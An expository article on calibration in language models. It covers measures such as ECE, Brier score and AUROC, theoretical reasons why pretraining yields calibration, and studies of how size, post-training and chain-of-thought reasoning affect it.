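# Whether the calibration of AI systems improves with scale and survives post-training and distribution shift

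## What is calibration, and how is it measured in an AI system?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecaster is right. If a system is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Some arguments about advanced AI assume that any sufficiently capable agent is calibrated. One holds that such agents would never fight each other because of misperception, since each would know its real chances of winning. Whether capability brings calibration is an empirical question, and researchers can partly test it on existing systems. They can give a language model a huge number of questions with known answers and count how often it is right at each level of confidence. They can repeat the count after each stage of training, and on questions unlike those the model learned from.

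Formally, a system is calibrated when

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

It is overconfident when its average confidence lies above the share of its answers that are right, and underconfident when it lies below.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 of them right. It gives the other 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The model is exactly calibrated at 60% but overconfident by ten points at 90%, since only 80% of those answers are right. Its confidence averages 75% over the whole set, and its accuracy is 70%.

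Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. The analyst sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|.$$

Half of the answers have a gap of 0.10 and half have none, so the ECE is 0.05. RMS calibration error squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root, which gives about 0.07 here. It is higher than the ECE because it gives large gaps more weight, and all of the error in this example is concentrated in half of the answers. If every answer had a gap of 0.05, both measures would be 0.05.

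The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The squared differences for the 100 answers add up to 20.5, so the Brier score is 0.205.

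A second forecaster knows only that answers of this kind are right 70% of the time, so it says 70% for every one. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the same case to show that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which answers are right. The meteorologist Brier (1950) made the same point when he introduced the score, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42. His scale adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his 0.42 is equivalent to 0.21 here. He warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are.

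The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the model scores 0.62.

| | The model | The model, saying 80% instead of 90% | 70% every time |
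|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, telling an 80% group from a 60% group improves the Brier score by 0.01 over the constant forecast, but half of that gain is lost when the model assigns 90% where 80% is true. Correcting the number recovers the loss without changing the AUROC, because the order of the answers stays the same. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's output scores by one fitted number to make its probabilities less or more extreme. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits that number on 1,000 separate questions and notes that the procedure lowers ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged. Rescaling therefore cannot improve a model's discrimination.

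The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which matters as soon as anyone rewards a forecaster for its score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper when a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper when no other report does as well. For a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected Brier score is

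$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

so every departure from the true belief costs something. A rule that looks just as sensible can fail here. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, someone who believes 60% would expect to lose 0.48 by saying so and only 0.40 by claiming certainty.

ECE is not proper in this sense, as the constant forecaster already shows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the starker example of a model that is wrong every time, states 0% confidence every time, and so has no calibration error. A weakness of the Brier score is that it mixes calibration with how predictable the questions are. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did not have the best Brier score, and that five scored worse than 0.1875, the score of a guesser who picks at random among four options and states 25% confidence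 each time. This guesser also beats the constant forecaster above, who is right on 70% of questions but scores 0.21, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 70% chance. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from the same set of cases.

### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

A weather forecaster announces a probability, but a language model's confidence can be measured in more than one way. The model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token.

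*Token-probability confidence* is the probability the model assigns to an answer, calculated as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers often adjust it for length or, on multiple-choice questions, divide it by the total for all the options. It measures the probability of one specific wording, but a true answer can be worded in many ways. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, by Jiang, Araki and colleagues, gives the example of a question about a character's personality whose listed answer was "devoted". The model gave that word a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated" a probability of 0.94.

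To measure *sampling confidence*, which avoids the problem of wording, a researcher asks the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning, and takes the share that agree. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, groups replies by matching their text and finds that accuracy rises with an answer's frequency in every model tested. For OpenAI's o1-preview, accuracy and frequency were roughly equal. But a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) sampled three more replies for each answer. In four of the nine errors it audited from a DeepSeek model, all three agreed with the original answer. On multiple-choice questions, a model may also favor a particular letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They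 Right?* (2026) shuffled the options of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and traced a meaningful share of the apparent confidence to the position of the options.

*Stated confidence* is the probability a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user can see, and it is available through any chat window. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Much larger models can also be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six labs routinely stated 90 to 100% confidence and were right far less often. It also reports that 72% of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or more, but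 this is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 90% would also give every wrong answer with 90% confidence.

The three signals need not agree. A token probability is the chance of one string following a particular text. Sampling confidence is the combined chance of all the strings that mean the same thing. Stated confidence, such as "90%", is text that the model generates by the same process as any other words. Researchers who report that a model is calibrated therefore need to say which signal they measured.

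A calibration result may also have to specify the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only how they measured the model's confidence in it. They had five open models answer four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations, with each model writing a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They then computed the token probability of the same guess in different contexts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the guess. Measured after the bare question, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations, but measured after the original prompt, they were overconfident in all 20. The ranking of answers by token probability changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the context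 changed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE.

When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked only for a probability, the models' stated confidence was, on average, only 0.056 higher for the correct answer than for another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the effect of context also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion.

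### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and its calibration can change at each stage. The first stage produces the *base model*, which is trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives. All later training is called *post-training*.

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example answers, so that the model learns to reply to a request rather than continue it. *Preference training* then trains the model to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains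 on the pairs directly, without a reward model. *Reasoning training*, the most recent addition, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning at length (a chain of thought) and is rewarded when its final answer matches a known solution or passes a test. Developers vary the order of these stages and often mix them.

The training objective changes after pretraining. In pretraining, a model is penalized for any probability it fails to put on the actual next token. Standard preference training rewards the answer people prefer, and reasoning training rewards the answer that passes a check. Neither objective measures how much confidence the model expressed.

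Developers publish little about how post-training affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did document how RLHF affected calibration. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who often cannot access the base model or a commercial system's token probabilities.

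### Which questions, and who marks them

A model's calibration score depends on the questions used to measure it. A forecaster who always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated on questions they get right 70% of the time, but the same forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points on a harder set where they get half right. A model can therefore look calibrated on the questions its developers tuned it on and be miscalibrated on others.

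Selection can produce the same effect on a large scale. Suppose someone keeps only the 30 questions that the model in the example got wrong. Its accuracy on those is zero, its average confidence is 70%, and its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.70. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the source of the most cited calibration figures of recent years, was built in a similar way. It contains 2,500 expert-level questions, and it screened every submission against leading models and rejected those the models could answer. GPT-4o then got 2.7% of the questions right, with an RMS calibration error of 89 on a scale of 100, and DeepSeek-R1 got 8.5% right, with an error of 73. These models clearly stated high confidence in wrong answers. It is harder to say how overconfident they are on expert questions in general, because the screening removed many of the questions on which confidence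 would have been justified.

The answer keys of hard tests also contain mistakes, so a model that is right and confident can be scored as wrong and overconfident. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review Humanity's Last Exam and correct what they could. With the model itself unchanged, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the full set, and from 63 to 28 on the items where the experts had changed the question or the answer. Older tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, against an expert re-annotation that flagged 6.25% of them as faulty. If all of those had wrong keys, a model that was right 98% of the time and said so would appear to be right about 92% of the time.

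Binning and small samples distort ECE even when the answer key has no errors. In a bin of ten answers at 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model usually won't get exactly seven right, and the average gap from chance alone is about 0.11. With a thousand answers in the bin, it is about 0.01. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width, and the measured ECE was systematically large. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it hard to tell a good model from a very good one on a small test. Using bins that each hold the same number of answers reduces the bias.

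Bins that are too wide can understate calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. If 35 of the answers given with 60% confidence in the example had been right instead of 30, the model would be ten points underconfident in that group and ten points overconfident in the other, and its ECE would be 0.10. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the ECE would be zero.

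Last comes the grader. Free-text answers need someone, or more often another model, to decide whether "the Bard of Avon" counts as "Shakespeare". Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini for the job. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) writes down what an imperfect grader does. If the true accuracy is θ, and the grader accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *α* of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

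$$r = s\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta).$$

If a grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones marks the 100 answers, the measured accuracy of the 90% group falls from 80% to 78%, and that of the 60% group rises from 60% to 61%. The ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.065, and the 60% group, which was exactly calibrated, now looks slightly underconfident.

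## Why would training on text make a model calibrated?

Pretraining includes no exercise in judging confidence. At each step, the model's loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token}).$$

The training loss, called cross-entropy, is 0.11 nats for a token that the model gave a 90% probability and 2.30 nats for one that it gave 10%. (A nat is the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms.) Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so if "Paris" follows a certain kind of context 60% of the time, the model's expected loss is lowest when it gives "Paris" exactly 60%. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same loss, so *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applies the argument to that stage too, provided the training examples represent the task the model will face.

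The cost of overconfidence is easy to calculate. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and gets 60% of them right. If each question counts simply as right or wrong, its average loss is 0.696 nats, against 0.673 for a model that gives 60%. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question}.$$

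A rule that turns every 70% into 60% would recover this loss, and it requires no new knowledge about any of the questions.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits into the same parts:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency. Resolution is the improvement from sorting cases into groups with different frequencies. Reliability, despite its name, is the amount that miscalibration adds to the score. For the 100 answers in the previous section, the Brier score is 0.210 − 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.205, and the cross-entropy is 0.611 − 0.024 + 0.022 = 0.609. Stating 90% where the true frequency is 80% cancels half of the improvement from resolution under the Brier score but about nine-tenths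 of it under cross-entropy, because the logarithm penalizes confident errors more heavily.

### Calibration without perfect knowledge

A proper loss is lowest at the true probabilities, but no real model matches them exactly, and a model that doesn't may or may not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where minimizing a proper loss produces miscalibration. Half of the cases have the label 0 and an *x* spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have the label 1 and an *x* spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a 1 is zero below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, fits a single S-shaped curve, which rises through the middle stretch where the true probability is flat. It could also fit a constant 50%, which is perfectly calibrated,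 but the S-shaped curve has a lower loss.

Relabeling the outputs of that curve could lower its loss further, but logistic regression has no way to do this. Błasiok and colleagues proved that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs lowers its expected loss. To see why, suppose an event happens 60% of the time when the predictor gives 70%. Replacing 70% with 60% then lowers the loss. If the event happens 70% of the time, no replacement does better, because the loss is proper. This condition, *local loss optimality*, is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, since even the constant forecaster satisfies it.

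A trained model will satisfy the condition only approximately, so the paper also bounds the error that remains. Let the gap be the largest cut in cross-entropy that a gradual adjustment of the model's outputs could achieve. Let smCE be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. Then

$$2\,\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{gap} \;\le\; 4\,\text{smCE}.$$

The model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.10. Gradually adjusting its predictions could reduce its loss by at most 0.023 nats, just above the lower bound of 0.02 for an error of that size. If no gradual adjustment can reduce a model's loss by more than 0.0002 nats, its smooth calibration error cannot exceed 0.01.

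There are reasons to expect a large neural network to be nearly calibrated. A network can make a simple correction, such as "turn 70% into 60%", with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if such a correction reduced the loss, the network would already have learned it in training, or the developers would have added the layers. This argument is a heuristic, but they prove a related result for squared loss. If a developer chooses the model that minimizes loss plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity, and a correction adds at most one unit, the model's smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

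A companion paper, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), proves a stronger result. *Multicalibration* means calibration within every sizable group of inputs that some small network can pick out, not only on average. If a network is miscalibrated on a group that a network of *k* nodes can identify, adding *k* + 2 nodes can correct it and lower the loss. The lowest achievable squared loss starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so adding *k* + 2 nodes can reduce it by α or more at no more than (*k* + 2)/α network sizes. At every other size, a network with the lowest achievable loss has a multicalibration error of at most √α. With *k* = 1,000 and α = 0.01, there are at most 100,200 exceptional sizes, and the error elsewhere is at most 0.1. The theorem concerns what networks of a given size can represent, and does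 not establish that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the network with the lowest loss.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It takes all the strings to which a base model gives more than some threshold probability and multiplies their probabilities by a common factor. When the factor is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to it equals the gap between the model's total probability for those strings and their actual share of the text. If the model puts 70% on strings that make up 60% of the text, the slope is 0.1, and scaling down their probabilities lowers the loss. A small gap is a weaker property than a low ECE because it is measured at a single threshold.

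The same paper shows that a calibrated base model will still produce falsehoods. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, and a model that has not memorized a birthday can only spread its probability over many plausible dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, then by the paper's analysis a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A base model that never made such errors would have to be miscalibrated, for instance because it always answered "I don't know" where the training text gives a date.

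This argument depends on the loss being low on new data, but training minimizes it on the training data. Earlier image classifiers were often trained on small datasets until they fit every example. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes how this leads to overconfidence. Once a network cleanly separates the classes in its training set, it is right on nearly all of those examples, so near-certain predictions are calibrated there. On new images, the same predictions are too confident. Most large language models go through their training data only once, so nearly every passage is new to the model during training, and the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text.

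### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far covers only the next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, but most answers are longer, and calibration on single tokens does not guarantee calibration over long passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that errors build up over such passages at about the same rate in large models as in small ones. Next-token training also does not label "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why base models are nevertheless calibrated about the meaning of their answers.

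They start with a function *B* that sorts the responses *z* to a question *x* into classes with the same meaning, such as all the ways of answering "Paris". The probability of a class is the total for all the strings in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest total probability, $k^*$, and the model's confidence is that probability, $c_x = \pi_x(k^*)$. In practice, researchers estimate this confidence by sampling, so it is a form of sampling confidence.

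Suppose the top class is right on only 60% of the questions where $c_x$ is 70%. To lower its confidence, the model would have to reduce the probability of every string in the top class at once. Let τ be any function that assigns each level of confidence a number between −1 and 1. The corrected model is

$$p_\tau(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} e^{\tau(c_x)}\, p(z \mid x) & \text{if } B_x(z) = k^*,\\[2pt] p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

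In the example, τ is −0.44. The correction multiplies the probability of every "Paris" string by 0.64 and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one, which lowers the total probability of the "Paris" strings from 70% to 60%. This reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question, the same as in the simple case, because the relative probabilities of the different wordings stay the same.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such correction lowers its loss. In symbols, with *y* for the reference answer,

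$$\Pr(\text{top class is right} \mid c_x = c) = c \;\text{ for every } c$$

holds exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln p(y \mid x)\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln p_\tau(y \mid x)\bigr] \;\text{ for every } \tau.$$

The theorem holds for any way of sorting responses into classes, however arbitrary, so it does not by itself explain why a model should be calibrated about meanings in particular. Whether a model is calibrated about meanings depends on which corrections it can learn.

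A language model writes one token at a time, so it cannot adjust whole strings directly. To produce the corrected distribution, it would have to multiply the probability of each candidate for the next token by

$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(c_x)} - 1\bigr)\, g$$

and rescale, where *g* is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes that token. In the example, if the first token "Paris" settles the answer, *g* is 1 and the factor is 0.64. If "Rome" rules Paris out, *g* is 0 and the factor is 1. If "The" leaves the answer as open as before, *g* is 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. This is easy arithmetic for a network that already has $c_x$ and *g*. The model must therefore be able to predict how its own answers will be distributed, even before it starts writing. It doesn't need to know which answer is right.

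The full explanation is a chain of three steps, and only one of them has a complete proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own distribution of answers, it can easily learn the corrections. | Partial: a proof that a small circuit could compute them, but not that training would find it |
| If a model can easily learn the corrections, pretraining has already made all those that lower the loss. | An assumption, with partial support from the multicalibration theorem |
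| If no correction lowers the loss, the model is calibrated. | Proved, along with the converse |

The explanation covers only confidence in the top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers together would require a much larger family of corrections, which Nakkiran and colleagues consider too large for a model to learn.

### Testing the explanation on open models

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction does not cover models after training with a different objective, such as RLHF, DPO or reasoning training. It also does not cover models that reason before answering, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

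Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of questions with free-form answers: grade-school math problems (GSM8K), harder, mostly competition-level math problems (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and short factual questions (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for math only, a chain of thought. They sampled 50 responses to each question and, where text matching was not enough, had another language model extract the answers and group them by meaning. Fifty samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer to a single question, with a standard error of about seven percentage points when the true share is 50%, but each evaluation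 covered up to 10,000 questions. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, which replaces the bins of ordinary ECE with a moving average.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. On the harder math problems, the 4, 8 and 14 billion parameter Qwen3 base models all had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. The similarity between the two answer styles matters for the theory because full sentences allow far more wordings of the same answer. Calibration has also been more consistent across these models than across image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Language-model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while classifier developers watch the error rate and often continue after the loss starts rising.

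Many instruct models (those post-trained to follow instructions) were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Developers change many things between a base model and its instruct version, so the most informative comparison uses three models with the same origin: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). With full-sentence answers, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning keeps the proper loss and DPO does not. However, this is only one family of models, and the theory cannot explain the direction of the error, because a model trained without a proper loss could become overconfident or underconfident, or happen to stay calibrated. Explaining the overconfidence requires an account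 of what preference training rewards.

Even base models were poorly calibrated on math when they used a chain of thought. The same three Qwen3 models had calibration errors of 0.20 to 0.23 when they reasoned first. They were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the subject itself was not the cause. Base models that reasoned were systematically underconfident. Instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

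The underconfidence results partly from how the experiment defines an answer. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at each problem reach the right number and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then right almost every time, but its confidence is only 60%. That figure would be accurate for a single attempt picked at random, which is right 60% of the time. By contrast, when a calibrated model answers directly and 60% of its samples agree, their shared answer is right on only about 60% of such questions.

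### Predicting calibration without an answer key

The condition concerns the model's own answers, so a researcher can check it without knowing which ones are right. To do this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small adapters, which are weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. They trained each adapter to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers over 50 samples. In the chain-of-thought style, the adapter had to predict the model's final number without writing out the reasoning. They measured how hard the task was by the KL divergence between the adapter's distribution and the model's.

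They ran this test on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each answering in all three styles. The models were well calibrated where the adapter could predict their answers well. However, the correlation rests on only 15 points from one model family, and most of the points that were both hard to predict and poorly calibrated come from chain of thought, so it largely repeats the contrast between reasoning and answering directly. The smallest model is a more informative exception, because it was also hard to predict and poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences without reasoning.

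Apart from such cases, model size had little effect on calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, since developers rarely publish how they trained their models. Among base models that answered directly, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were mostly well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with size. The theory does not require such improvement, because a weak model can be calibrated if its samples disagree often enough.

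Overconfident models of different accuracy are harder to compare because an overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate. At 90% accuracy, for example, the error is at most 0.10, which a model reaches if it always puts 100% on one answer. A stronger model may therefore be better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Among the overconfident combinations of model and style, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond this limit. The underconfident combinations also showed little relation, except that calibration error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%.

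### What the theory leaves out

The theory strictly applies only to a model tested on the same distribution of questions and answers it trained on. No base model trains only on trivia or only on school math, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data is so large and varied that a model may behave as if it had trained on each of these sets, provided the questions and prompt style are not unusual. Calibration on several sets at once also requires the model to tell them apart. If it cannot, overconfidence on one set could offset underconfidence on another, and no correction based on confidence alone would lower the overall loss.

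A more basic limit is that next-token training rewards matching the text, which may be wrong. If 80% of the passages that answer a certain question repeat a popular misconception, the model minimizes its loss by giving the misconception a probability of 80%, even though it is false. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions, but they did not test this.

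They also measured only sampling confidence and left open whether stated confidence becomes calibrated under some kinds of training. The argument from next-token loss does not directly apply to stated confidence. When a base model completes the sentence "I am this sure of my answer:", its loss depends on how well it predicts the number a human author would have written, which need not match the share of the model's own samples that agree on the answer.

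## Does calibration improve as models become larger and more capable?

Since 2017, researchers have measured how the calibration of deep networks changes with their size. The results have depended on the kind of model and on how closely the test data resembled the training data.

### Classifiers, 2017 to 2021

Early evidence suggested that scale made calibration worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs sorted into 100 classes. A 5-layer network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. When they varied depth and width separately, expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both.

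Guo and colleagues attributed this to the overfitting described in the previous section, which is worse in larger networks because they can reach a lower training loss. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so the network was getting better at choosing the class as its probabilities got worse. They did not claim that size itself was the cause. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, also improved calibration, even at strengths well above the one that gave the best accuracy.

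Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found a much weaker trend. Within most families, larger models still had somewhat higher calibration error on ordinary test images after temperature scaling had removed each model's average over- or underconfidence. But size could not explain the differences between families. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of convolutional networks, and neither changing BiT's size nor pretraining it on more data closed the gap. One BiT model had the same ECE, 0.0185, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. On images unlike the training set, such as blurred photographs and drawings, larger models were instead better calibrated.

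The same split appeared in text. In *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Dan and Roth (2021) fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, with 4 to 110 million parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On test sentences from the same source as the training data, the smallest model had an ECE of 2.6 points and the largest 2.7, although their accuracies were 82% and 89%. On sentences from several genres, the smallest model's ECE rose to 19.6 points and the largest model's only to 7.3.

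Part of that difference comes from accuracy. The smallest model was right on only 48% of the new sentences, against 70% for the largest, so it had more room to be overconfident. Dividing each ECE by the model's error rate gives 0.38 for the smallest and 0.24 for the largest, so the largest model still has an advantage, but a smaller one. In the other transfer test, from paraphrases on Quora to paraphrases on Twitter, the same division gives nearly equal results, 0.63 and 0.60. The training recipe mattered more than size. With label smoothing, which trains a model towards 90% for the right class instead of 100%, ECE on the several-genre collection fell to 3.7 points for the smallest model and 5.0 for the largest.

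### Base language models, 2022

All of these classifiers learned one narrow task from a fixed set of labels. Base language models differ, and in early tests their calibration improved with size. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Their first experiments used multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. Every answer is a single token, so the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer.

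In almost all cases, calibration error fell as the models grew. Including five worked examples in the prompt reduced it further. The largest model was close to calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for it. It was also close to calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions on which Nakkiran and colleagues would expect a base model to fail. The format may explain the TruthfulQA result, because the model sees the true answer next to the misconception before it chooses.

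Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so the improvement with size was not simply a by-product of getting more questions right. Nakkiran and colleagues later found that calibration did not improve with capability in free-form answers. Both results can be true, because a small model that has not fully learned to use a lettered list may assign poor probabilities to the letters while remaining calibrated when it answers in its own words.

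Good calibration also depended on the question format. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which forces a model to judge each option on its own rather than compare them. Accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. When the prompt instead offered a single answer and asked whether it was true or false, that model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

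#### Marking its own answers

The true-or-false format let Kadavath and colleagues ask a model whether its own answers were correct. The model answered a question, then saw that answer labeled as a "proposed answer" and chose between "True" and "False". They measured the probability it gave to "True", called P(True), on trivia, arithmetic, filling in missing words, grade-school math and writing short programs.

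P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination, so they seem mainly to have taught the models what numbers to give. Models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from small models than from large ones. A large model's mistakes are more plausible, and a model's own mistakes are necessarily answers it considered likely. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped on short answers, but less on math solutions and programs.

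Self-evaluation improved with size on most measures. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than answers overall, and this gap widened with model size. The Brier score is a less reliable guide to the trend because small models almost always failed on programming problems, so they could score well by marking everything "False".

#### Predicting success from the question alone

In the last experiment, Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to each model and trained the whole network to predict, from the question alone, the share of 30 sampled answers that would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, the larger models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, and the smallest models had higher errors.

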